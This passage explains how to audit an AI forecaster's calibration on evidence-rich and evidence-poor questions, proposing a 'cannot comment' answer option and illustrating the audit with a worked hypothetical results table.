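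When a model answers "true" 15 times out of 30, it may have no evidence or strong evidence on both sides, and the true-or-false format doesn't show which. Adding a third option, "cannot comment", could separate these two kinds of uncertainty. A good model would choose it nearly every time when it had no relevant evidence, but would divide its replies between "true" and "false" when the evidence conflicted. A forecasting system could then search more widely when evidence is missing and check the reliability of its sources when they conflict.

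Such an option would need testing on both kinds of question, since models might choose it whenever a subject sounds difficult. The published experiments with AutoDiscovery mainly measured whether findings that surprised the system also surprised people with advanced degrees, and about two thirds of the findings did. The experiments did not test forecasts on questions with little evidence.

### Auditing a forecaster

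Anyone who can run a forecaster on a few hundred questions can check for this failure directly.

1. Collect questions whose outcomes became known after the model's training ended. Run the forecaster using only news from before each forecast date, and hide market prices.
2. Sort the questions by the evidence that the search found, before looking at the outcomes. Count copies of one report as a single source, and have a person check that the articles are relevant.
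3. In each group, compare the forecaster's average confidence in the outcome it favored with how often that outcome happened. Record abstentions separately.
4. Remove the articles from the evidence-rich questions, turn off search and run the forecaster again. Tell it that the articles are unavailable, so that it doesn't treat their absence as a sign that nothing happened. Run each version several times and average the forecasts to reduce random variation.
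5. Compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy, and check whether the forecasts have moved toward the base rate.

Suppose an audit with 200 questions in each group gives these results.

| Questions | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-rich | 90% | 91% |
| Evidence-poor | 86% | 72% |
| Evidence-rich, with articles removed | 88% | 74% |

The forecaster is well calibrated on evidence-rich questions and about 14 points overconfident on evidence-poor ones. With 200 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2 to 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Harder questions can't fully explain it either, because the last row uses the same questions as the first, and removing the articles lowered accuracy by 17 points but confidence by only 2. If the answer to 80% of those questions was "no", the forecaster would have been right more often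 without the articles by always favoring "no".
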